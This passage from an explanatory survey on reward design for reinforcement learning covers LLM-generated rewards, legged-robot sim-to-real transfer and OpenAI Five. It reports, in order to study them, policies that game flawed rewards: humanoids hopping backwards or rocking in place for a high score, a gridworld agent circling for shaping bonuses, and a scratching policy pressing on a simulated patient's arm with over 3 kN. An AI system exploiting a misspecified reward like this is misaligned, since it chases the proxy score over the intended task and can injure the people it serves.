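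*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 study from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one round of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm had to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. PPO then trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, so a reward function can run without errors and still be useless for training. Eureka kept the best reward function, which had separate terms for behaviors such as reaching the button and pressing it, and prompted the model to revise it.

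*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) likewise found that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. But a search succeeds if it finds one good candidate. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. They did so even though the training algorithm's hyperparameters had been tuned for the human rewards, as *Eureka* notes.

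Like Singh and colleagues in 2009, Eureka searches for the reward that trains a given agent to the highest score on the task. Each search uses one algorithm and one environment, so even a perfect search would return the reward that best suits that pair, whether or not it works elsewhere.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Eureka has many successors that change the loop in different ways, and their papers are hard to compare because they use different language models, training budgets and tasks. The October study therefore introduced a common framework, BIRD, with implementations of 14 methods, and compared six of them on 21 tasks with simulated robots. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

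*REvolve* (2024) was the most consistent method. It keeps a population of reward functions and combines parts of them, instead of revising only the best one. It led on three of the four groups of tasks, while no other method consistently beat its rivals.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation
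- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- saving the version of each policy that earned the most from its own reward during training

Plausible ideas such as giving the model tips on reward design or keeping 16 surviving candidates showed no clear benefit. The researchers also tried 24 combinations of simple changes to one method. The final combination and a variant of it took the top two places overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

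### Why revision mostly changes the weights

Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums. For the button task, a reward might look like this:

reward = w₁ × reach + w₂ × press + w₃ × centre

The model sees how each reward term behaved during training, so the obvious edit is to raise or lower a weight. The BIRD researchers think this is why gains shrink in later rounds. If the arm never touches the button, the press term stays at 0, and raising its weight w₂ from 5 to 50 changes nothing. The arm may need a new term, such as one for approaching from above, but the numbers alone don't show this.

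The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward. On their scale, 0 means two rewards have the same best policies, and random rewards on the robot-arm tasks score about 0.65. Eureka's rewards scored about 0.2 and did not get closer over five rounds. Among the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Revision can therefore improve the policy without bringing the reward closer to the benchmark's. Later rounds may mainly make the reward easier for one algorithm to learn from, although the measurement cannot establish this.

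The candidates within a round can also be less varied than they look. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found two Eureka rewards for the four-legged Ant that were the same formula with different variable names. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this by giving the model separate instructions for changing the structure, changing the weights, combining good rewards and trying something unlike earlier attempts. Their system outperformed earlier ones on their own 17 tasks, but it had no clear lead in BIRD.

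Feedback is still useful on hard tasks. With a budget of 16 candidate rewards, Eureka got similar results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether higher benchmark scores reflected what people want, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated whether the policy completed its task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect.

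In HumanoidBench tasks that required a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. The fault is therefore in the benchmark's reward, which the methods that use a task score had also used to rank their candidates. An automated designer can write a reward that is very effective at training a policy to score well on a flawed benchmark reward.

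Another policy, which had to scratch a patient's itch, also scored well on its benchmark's reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, and both helped write the study, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would call natural. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the hopping policy's reward and the force on the arm don't depend on the ratings, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible.

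Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when they told a humanoid to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw or kick the package, which still counted as success once the package arrived. Their system, RDA, divides the instruction into steps. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, then scores each step and describes what went wrong. The resulting policies followed the instructions better and succeeded about as often.

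However, the final scores for how well policies followed instructions came from another vision-language model, which may share the first model's blind spots. In BIRD, the judging model's scores on a 0-to-1 scale were off by an average of about 0.42 for good policies, almost twice its error for the rest. A video may also not show how hard a robot is pressing, which a force reading would have revealed immediately for the scratching robot.

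### A bonus for every step forward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why rewards written by language models fail. The main task was DoorKey, in which an agent in a small gridworld has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward added 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps forward earned 1, about as much as the goal itself. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The reward was misspecified, and longer training would probably have produced more circling.

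Their remedy is to train the agent briefly, check for signs of common faults and send the language model a warning with the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns that the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model can revise the reward up to three times before full training.

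The table shows average success rates for DoorKey and for KeyCorridor, another gridworld task. All policies trained with PPO.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written once by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
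| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

The full procedure repaired most of the failures. The general list of faults may account for most of this improvement, and the specific warnings for little of it, because the last two automated versions differ by no more than chance could explain. Wang and colleagues then gave the model that list, with full details of the environment, before it wrote its first reward. After revision, success rose from 79.2% to 94.6% on DoorKey and fell from 52.1% to 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six changes was statistically reliable. It therefore makes sense to tell the model about common faults before it writes anything.

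A diagnostic rule can also introduce a fault. When Wang and colleagues applied theirs to the walking robots, the software recorded a success rate of 0 because these tasks have no success condition. With returns in the hundreds or thousands and a success rate of 0, every round triggered a warning of reward hacking, and the model removed shaping that had been helping. A different rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance. For Hopper, training longer on the ordinary reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original revision procedure.

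In an experiment that trained policies on five generated rewards, with five random seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey but only 7% of the variation in return on Hopper. These estimates are rough, particularly for Hopper, but they suggest that when a search trains only one policy per reward on a task like Hopper, the winning reward may just have had a lucky run.

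Outside robotics, *medR* (2026) also found consistently poor results when language models wrote reward code for choosing medical treatments from recorded patient data. One reward for treating sepsis scored well on survival but much worse on a measure of unnecessary or unsafe treatment.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All these methods train a policy to find out whether a reward is any good. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs no training. It is the score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and its full formula allows for ties:

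TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward ranks in the same order as a person does, and Q is the number it ranks in the opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is based on Kendall's tau and, like it, runs from −1 to 1.

The earlier driving reward gave 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Suppose a person ranks four behaviours from best to worst: arriving safely, staying parked, a risky policy that crashes one trip in ten, and crashing every time. Changing the crash penalty changes the score:

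| Reward for a crash | Average return of the risky policy | Compared with staying parked | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | Higher | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | Equal | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | Lower | 1 |

Even a score of 1 covers only the behaviours on the list. With a crash penalty of 100, a policy that crashes one trip in 20 still has an average return of 4.5, more than the parked car. The person therefore has to include behaviours that a faulty reward might favour, such as walking in circles in DoorKey. Comparisons that almost any reward would pass are of little use. While developing their new methods, the BIRD researchers checked whether each generated reward gave an expert a higher return than a random policy, and this check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

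Muslimani and colleagues proved that adding potential-based shaping to a reward leaves its score unchanged if all the behaviours start from the same states and there is no time limit. In Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld, scores based on 12 recordings closely matched those based on 1,200, so the ranking need not take long, at least in environments this small.

A second user study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave eleven practitioners a harder task. They adjusted eight reward weights for LunarLander, using 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. Everyone could see the return their reward gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward.

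The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average with the coefficient, compared with 20% without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The published average and standard error for the five people without the coefficient are consistent with one reward that nearly always worked and four that nearly always failed. If so, one more working reward would have doubled that group's average. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported less mental effort, although they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group. Agents trained with the game's standard reward landed on the pad every time.

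To avoid this manual work, the researchers also had a program choose weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. The smooth version limits the influence of any single pair of clips that the reward orders wrongly, which should help when people make mistakes. With 148 pairs, the program's LunarLander rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard method of learning from preferences, but this difference could be due to chance.

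### Do the chosen rewards still work after a change?

Eureka's results show on many tasks that automated search can find better rewards than experts wrote. They do not show whether the best reward would remain the best with another training algorithm. BIRD uses one algorithm for each group of tasks and never transfers a reward from one algorithm to another. Lee and colleagues trained only with SAC, and Wang and colleagues only with PPO.

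How much the reward matters depends on the algorithm. The BIRD researchers chose PPO with default settings for the robot-arm tasks because a stronger algorithm solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. This is encouraging for anyone who uses one of these rewards with a stronger algorithm. But a stronger policy can also exploit a fault in the reward that a weaker one did not, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulator.

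*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* is still the most direct test of switching to a new algorithm. Its additions also helped algorithms other than the one used to develop them, but they included new state descriptions as well as a reward, so the reward alone may not explain the improvement.

*REvolve* provides the best evidence on how these rewards perform in a changed environment. It used its best driving reward to train new policies from scratch in two new settings, one with a different landscape and marked lanes, and the other with more cars, which also manoeuvred actively. In both, the reward still beat Eureka's and one written by experts, which is evidence against bad overfitting. Performance was weaker in heavy traffic, and *REvolve* suggests this was because the policy's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, a problem that a new reward would not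 fix.

Muslimani and colleagues tested a smaller change in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They learned a reward for fast driving from recordings of 19 cars, then trained a policy to drive all 552 cars in the game on the same track. The policy averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 276 for one trained on the standard reward. But the learned reward had only one learned weight, for progress along the track, so it could not overfit much. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, tests a larger change by running its policies on real robots.

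A broader test would train the four best rewards again with a second algorithm, using five seeds each. This would add only 20 runs to the 40 policies that a typical BIRD search trains. Comparing the results on the task metric would show whether the order of the rewards changes. If the top reward falls behind one it had beaten, the team should keep the other reward or repeat the search whenever the algorithm changes.

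## Legged robots: from simulator to machine

Walking robots usually learn in a simulator, where thousands of copies can fall over without breaking anything. The policy then runs on a real robot, where the motors, joints and floor never quite match the simulated ones. Roboticists call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. Every such project therefore changes the environment configuration at least once, after the designers have fitted the reward and the policy to the simulator.

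### A reward for walking

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 48 numbers, including the robot's tilt, its joint angles and the speed an operator has requested. It outputs a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller converts into a torque:

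torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The gain k_p makes the joint stiffer and k_d damps its movement. PPO trained the policy on 4,096 simulated robots in about three hours.

The reward has 19 terms. The table lists eight of them, with the problems one would expect from a badly chosen weight.

| Term | Weight | If too weak | If too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the requested speed | 5 | The robot lags or stands still | It lunges and slips |
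| Timing of the footsteps | 10 | It shuffles or hops | It keeps one gait when another would be better |
| Lifting the feet about 8 cm | 5 | Feet drag and catch | High steps waste energy |
| Change in action since the last step | −1.5 | Motors jitter | The robot reacts too slowly to a push |
| Joint torque | −0.0005 | Motors waste energy and heat up | The legs sag |
| Squared force on the feet | −0.00002 | Hard landings damage the robot | It creeps |
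| Joint at its position limit | −100 | Joints hit their stops | Strides become too short |
| Thigh touching the ground | −10 | Legs scrape | The robot avoids useful crouching |

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose several reward weights in response to such problems. They set the penalty for reaching a joint limit to 100 because joints had reached their limits for a single time step in earlier training runs. The speed, turning, footstep and foot-height terms together add up to at most about 25 per time step, so one joint at its limit cancels the maximum reward from four time steps. Penalties for leg contact stopped the calves from scraping the ground when the robot walked backwards.

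The size of a weight is a poor guide to the importance of its term. The penalty is 0.00002 × 60² ≈ 0.07 for a foot that presses down with 60 N and 1.8 for one that lands with 300 N.

If penalties are too large, a robot can earn more reward by standing still than by walking. The speed term is 5 × e^(−error), so if the operator requests 1 m/s, a robot moving at exactly that speed earns 5 and one that stands still earns 1.84. Ignoring the other terms, walking earns more only if it adds less than 3.16 in penalties. If the smoothness penalty for walking is 2, walking is better, but doubling the penalty's weight raises it to 4 and makes standing still better.

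Even larger penalties can make falling the best option. If every step has a total reward of −1, the robot can stop the losses by falling and ending the episode. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) prevent this by setting negative step totals to zero and adding a small bonus for staying up. They also phase in the penalties as the policy improves, much as Knox and colleagues recommended for crash penalties in driving.

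Some objectives are hard to simulate. The torque penalty is a proxy for energy use, but a robot's total power consumption also depends on factors the simulator leaves out. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) therefore splits the reward into terms that a simulator can calculate and terms measured on the real robot, and uses the measured terms to fine-tune the policy. Smoothness is another example. According to *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), it typically needs a much higher weight on real hardware than in simulation.

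### Why another robot needs different numbers

NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, a widely used training framework, comes with separate default rewards for different robots. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) lists the default reward weights for eight four-legged robots, including the following three. The ANYmal-D and the B2 are much heavier than the Go1.

| Term | ANYmal-D | Unitree Go1 | Unitree B2 |
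|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the requested speed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Body tilt | −5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Squared joint torque | −0.000025 | −0.0002 | −0.00002 |

The torque weight for the Go1 is ten times that for the B2, although the same company makes both. Suppose each of the Go1's 12 joints applies 10 N·m and each of the B2's applies 40 N·m (invented figures). With their own torque weights, the Go1 loses 0.24 per step and the B2 loses 0.38. With the Go1's torque weight, the B2 would lose 3.84, more than twice the 1.75 it can earn for matching the requested speed and turning rate. The B2 would therefore be penalised heavily for the torque it needs to hold itself up, even though the intended behaviour is the same.

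Scaling reward terms to each robot can remove much of the retuning. Bohlinger and Peters use the same 23 terms and weights for 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. They average the joint penalties over the number of joints and scale other terms to the robot's size or mass. For instance, the minimum time a foot should stay in the air grows with the robot's size. Some retuning remains because each robot still has its own controller gains and standing posture. The experiments were all run in simulation.

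Thresholds in metres cause a different problem, because a smaller robot may be unable to reach them. *CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) transfers behaviour learned for one humanoid, the Unitree G1, to three others. Of the 41 reward functions written for the G1, 26 depend on the height of the arm tips, and some of these require at least 1.0 m. The paper objects that this is impossible for a robot "only 0.66 m tall". However, 0.66 m is the median pelvis height of the smallest robot, the Booster T1, in the recorded motions, not its full height or its reach.

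The remedy does not depend on that figure. Do and colleagues adapted the same 40 human motions to every robot and recorded how high the arm tips were in each frame. They then convert a threshold θ for the G1 into one for robot r:

θ_r = the height in robot r's data with the same quantile as θ in the G1's data

The G1's arm tips are below 1.0 m in 93.8% of frames. The same quantile is at 0.82 m for the T1 and 1.157 m for a robot called M3, so a threshold set at this quantile is about equally demanding for every robot. This makes sense if the reward is for raising the arms, but not if it is for reaching a shelf, since the shelf is still at 1.0 m.

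The average normalised return was 0.18 with commands calculated for the G1, and 0.43 with rewards converted in this way and applied to each robot's own motion data. The T1 gained least, from 0.23 to 0.26. The two methods also used different motion data, so the new thresholds may account for only part of the gain.

### Randomising the simulator

A sound reward can still produce a policy that works only with the simulator's exact physics. To try to prevent this, designers vary the physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. They choose a range for each quantity that the simulator may have wrong or that will change in use. Each simulated robot gets its own values, drawn at random from these ranges. The policy usually doesn't receive the values, so it has to learn a way of walking that works for most of them.

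Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, the mass of each body part from 0.8 to 1.3 times its normal value, and the centre of mass by up to 2.5 cm. They also added sensor noise and rough ground, and pushed the robot every 10 to 15 seconds.

An invented example shows why the width of the friction range used in training matters. Suppose a fast gait receives a reward of 10 if friction is at least 0.5, but below that the robot slips and receives 0. A cautious gait receives 6 at any friction above 0.1. The policy can't measure friction, and training samples it uniformly from the range.

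| Friction in training | Average for the fast gait | Average for the cautious gait | Gait learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10 | 6 | Fast |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 8.3 | 6 | Fast |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 5.6 | 6 | Cautious |

A policy trained on the narrowest friction range overfits to good floors and falls on a wet one. Training on the widest range makes the robot slow everywhere, including on the dry floors where it may spend nearly all its time. The middle range includes frictions at which the fast gait fails, but they are so rare that the fast gait is still the best choice. The robot can therefore still fail at frictions inside its training range. If the range includes conditions in which no gait works, training in those conditions only adds noise, and the policy may fail to learn at all.

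Some simulator settings can be fitted to measurements from the real robot instead of guessed. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a policy for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot in an uncorrected simulator and ran it on the real machine. They then searched for the joint friction and motor limits that made the simulated joint movements and actions most like the recorded ones. The fitted friction was 0.18 N·m at the knees and 0.008 N·m at the hips. They retrained with these values and a measured command delay, and Spot ran at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

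Miller and colleagues kept the joint friction and motor limits fixed during training and randomised things that vary between outings, such as the ground and up to 2.5 kg of added or removed mass. This division is sensible because, as they warn, randomisation can reduce performance and precision. One round of fitting was enough, although they note that the reward may need some retuning when the simulator changes.

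Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a small network on recordings from a real Go1 robot to predict each motor's torque. Transfer to the robot went badly without this network, but with it the Go1 followed changing speed commands about as well as its built-in controller did and recovered from three increasingly hard kicks.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the joint torques during training, so that the policy also learns to handle motor and contact effects that nobody has modelled. Designers don't have to list every possible error, but they still have to decide how large the disturbances should be.

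### DrEureka's automated ranges

DrEureka, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to choose both the reward and the randomisation ranges. It starts with Eureka's search for a reward, but the instructions also ask for safety terms, such as limits on torque. It then trains a policy on the selected reward and runs it while changing one physical quantity at a time, recording the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. The language model uses these values to propose 16 sets of quantities to randomise, with ranges within the recorded limits. DrEureka then trains new policies on each set with PPO.

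The researchers tested the policies on a real Go1, which had to walk along a 5 m track at 2 m/s.

| Reward and randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka's reward, no safety terms or randomisation | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best set | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
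| DrEureka's reward, people's ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, full measured limits as ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges chosen without measured limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Eureka's policy could not walk on the real robot, while DrEureka's reward produced a policy that walked at 1.21 m/s even without randomisation. The safety terms in DrEureka's reward may therefore have helped more than the randomisation did. Ma and colleagues point out that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors, so a search based only on the simulated score tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

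The policies in the last two rows were trained on ranges that were too wide. The measured limits for friction ran from 0 to 10, far beyond the friction of ordinary floors, and policies trained on the full limits used excessive force at the hips. When the language model chose ranges without seeing any limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that the researchers counted them as failures. Many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off.

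The comparison with people is less clear, because the human-designed policy had learned to walk at many speeds, while DrEureka's had trained only for this task. DrEureka's best set was also chosen by testing 16 sets on the real robot, because DrEureka cannot identify the best one in simulation. A team with a fragile or dangerous robot could not test candidates so freely.

DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had a working reward. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, with a loose safety strap, compared with 11 seconds in simulation. The simulator could not model the soft ball properly, but it applied a wide range of disturbances that made the simulated task harder in other ways.

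### Fewer terms and faster retraining

A reward with 20 terms has 20 weights that a designer can overfit to one robot. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025) uses fewer than ten terms, covering speed, foot height, posture, foot placement, staying upright and smooth actions. Nearly the same terms worked for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and for three algorithms, including PPO. This suggests that the reward is not overfitted to one robot or algorithm, although the paper does not compare it directly with a longer reward.

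Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, with randomised friction, mass, controller gains and delays. PPO was considerably slower. Speed matters because the first policy on a new robot often reveals an error in the simulator, and each correction requires another training run. At 15 minutes per run, a team can correct several errors in a day. The discount factor still had to be tuned for each task, with 0.97 working best for walking and 0.99 for copying a dance.

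A single policy that works on many robots could remove the need to retrain for each one. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* adapts DreamerV3 to take ten numbers describing a robot's body, such as its proportions and mass. The researchers trained it on seven robots and tested it on a new eighth one. It also ran on a real Go1 and a real ANYmal-D, completing ten one-minute trials on each without falling.

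| Real robot | Speed error, shared policy | Speed error, policy trained for that robot |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | 0.30 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Unitree Go1 | 0.34 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

The new robot needed no reward tuning because no training took place on it. The seven training robots kept their default rewards, which differed widely in scale. The total reward for a full episode was about 350 for Spot and 25 for the ANYmal-D. Training failed unless the program normalised the rewards for each robot. The method has so far been limited to flat ground and four-legged robots with 12 joints.

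Do and colleagues found that transfer between humanoid robots was more limited. They used two robots to train the network that translates recorded motions into commands, then tested it on a third. When the third robot was the M3, which resembles one of the training robots, the network achieved 89% of the possible tracking improvement over random commands, but it achieved only 13% when the third was the smaller T1.

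### Adapting without retraining

A policy can adjust to some changes by comparing its predictions with its sensor readings. The shared four-legged policy uses recent readings to correct its internal model. In simulation, when the researchers added a payload or weakened the motors, it lasted 75–84% as long as normal before falling, even though its description of the body was now wrong. A similar policy without such a model did much worse when the researchers gave it incorrect body descriptions.

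Other policies let the operator change the reward after training. AMOR (Alegre et al.) uses seven reward terms and draws new weights at random for every training episode. The policy takes these weights as input and learns a different behaviour for each combination. Suppose a fast gait scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for smoothness, and a gentle gait scores 0.7 and 0.8. The gentle gait earns more reward if the two terms are weighted equally, but the fast gait earns more if accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and smoothness 0.2.

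| Weights (accuracy, smoothness) | Fast gait | Gentle gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If the real robot shakes with the upper weights, the operator can enter the lower ones and get the gentle gait without the new training run that an ordinary policy would need. Alegre and colleagues used this method to transfer fast, difficult movements to a real robot. But the operator can only rebalance terms that were in the reward during training, so changing the weights can't add a penalty for hard landings if the reward didn't include one.

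*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the operator choose between moving well and protecting a load. This required a change to the training schedule, because such schedules often move a robot to easier ground if it hasn't travelled far, and a robot told to protect its load should travel slowly.

CrossBFM can follow a new reward formula without further training. It scores a library of recorded poses with the formula. Each pose has a code that represents a behaviour, and CrossBFM averages these codes, giving the highest-scoring poses the most weight, then passes the average to the policy. However, the robot can only produce behaviour similar to what is in the library.

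*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that receives only its recent rewards and actions, with no camera or joint readings, and chooses actions based on whether the reward rises or falls. It therefore keeps working after a change of sensors, provided the robot can still calculate the reward. In three simple simulated tasks, such policies achieved 66–95% of the performance of ordinary ones. They need a reward that gives information at almost every step, and they perform worse on tasks with more dimensions, so they are unlikely to control a whole legged robot. The method also assumes that the dynamics stay the same, but a new payload or motor would change them.

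### What to recheck after a change

An operator adding a new payload should check both its weight and its position against the training ranges. Suppose a robot with a 12 kg body carries a 3 kg load mounted 15 cm above the body's centre of mass. The total is 1.25 times the original mass, within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 used for the Go1. But the centre of mass rises by 3 × 15 / 15 = 3 cm, which is outside the 2.5 cm range. A 2 kg load in the same place would raise it by 2.1 cm, keeping both the mass and the centre of mass within range.

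If the team retrains with the payload, it also has to check any reward thresholds set in physical units. The humanoid reward in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* penalises landing forces above 1,100 N. A robot that normally lands with 1,000 N incurs no penalty, but if a payload raises this to 1,150 N, the robot is penalised at every step and may learn to shuffle.

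A new motor makes the old friction values, torque limits and any learned motor model unreliable, so the team should record new data before retraining. For a new surface, the most relevant property to check is friction, along with slope, roughness and softness. Ma and colleagues tested their policy on artificial grass and with socks on the robot's feet. Simple tests like these can reveal a problem before the robot is used on a real job. Slow tests with a support strap are a sensible start, but they don't show whether the robot will slip at full speed.

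Firmware can change the dynamics without any visible change to the robot. If an update halves k_p, the same target angle produces half the torque from the controller's proportional term. Delays, sensor filters and the policy's update rate also matter. The Go1 policy trained at 50 steps a second moved better on the real robot at 100, so changing the rate can help, but it needs testing. The sign of a reading can also differ between robots. In CrossBFM, the T1 measures waist rotation in the opposite direction from the other humanoids.

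For any of the four changes, the operator can run the same scripted commands before and after the change and compare the joint movements, as Miller and colleagues did between Spot and its simulator. If the movements still match and the robot does its job, the old policy can stay. If the movements differ, the team should first correct the simulator and retrain with the same reward. The reward needs retuning if the new policy scores well in the corrected simulator but still walks badly there.

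## OpenAI Five: keeping an agent through changes to its game

OpenAI Five, an agent that played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its game, inputs and network kept changing. Starting again after every change is less practical at that length than for a walking robot that trains in 15 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team kept training one policy through these changes, and what happened when they trained a second agent from scratch at the end.

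In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 time steps. Copies of one policy network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by playing against itself and its older versions, using PPO. In April 2019 the agent beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting those its opponents abandoned. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items.

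### A reward written once

The task metric was winning, but one result per 20,000 steps is a very sparse signal. The team therefore wrote a shaped reward at the start of the project, from its own knowledge of the game. These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
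| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy partly offsets the reward for the gold and experience that a kill brings. If a kill brings 300 of each (an invented figure), the hero earns 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, minus the 0.6 penalty, for a total of 1.8. A game update that halved the gold for a kill would cut this total to 0.9, even with the same reward formula.

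The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams' totals always add up to zero. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate training. After 30 minutes, a unit of gold counts for 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 of its original value.

The last adjustment shares rewards within the team:

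r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Here ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is a weight called team spirit. Suppose one hero receives a reward of 3 and the other four receive nothing, so the average is 0.6. At τ = 0.3, the first hero's reward becomes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28 and the others get 0.18 each. At τ = 1, all five get 0.6. Full sharing matches the real goal, but a low τ makes it easier for each hero to learn which of its actions led to reward. The team raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training.

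The team also changed other hyperparameters. It lengthened the horizon, the span of game time over which future rewards count, from 60 to 840 seconds. The horizon equals the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so this raised γ from about 0.998 to 0.9998. The team cut the entropy weight to a tenth of its initial value and varied the learning rate between 0.00005 and 0.000001. It had no computing power to spare for separate tests, so it tried many of these changes on the main run and reversed those that failed. In the days before an August 2018 tournament, where OpenAI Five lost both games, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand.

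The reward needed much less attention. Berner and colleagues made only minor changes to it when new game versions appeared, and report that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. They added the lane penalty after the heroes began to crowd into a single lane, but found in a later test that the lane assignments had provided little benefit. An agent trained only on wins and losses also learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though much more slowly. Dota 2 may be an easier game than most to design a reward for, since gold, experience and destroyed buildings all help a team to win.

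### How surgery carries a policy over

The training setup changed because the developers had new ideas about the network and its inputs, they gradually let the policy control more of the game, and the game's publisher kept releasing updates, about once every two weeks according to OpenAI. Many of these changes altered the size of the network, so the old weights no longer fitted. The team used a method it called surgery to convert the old network into one of the new shape that played equally well, then continued training.

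Berner and colleagues report over twenty surgeries. Their table of successful surgeries and major changes has 15 dated entries, several of which combine more than one change. Only three entries are for new versions of Dota 2. Most of the others add information, items or actions, and one doubles the size of the network's memory layer.

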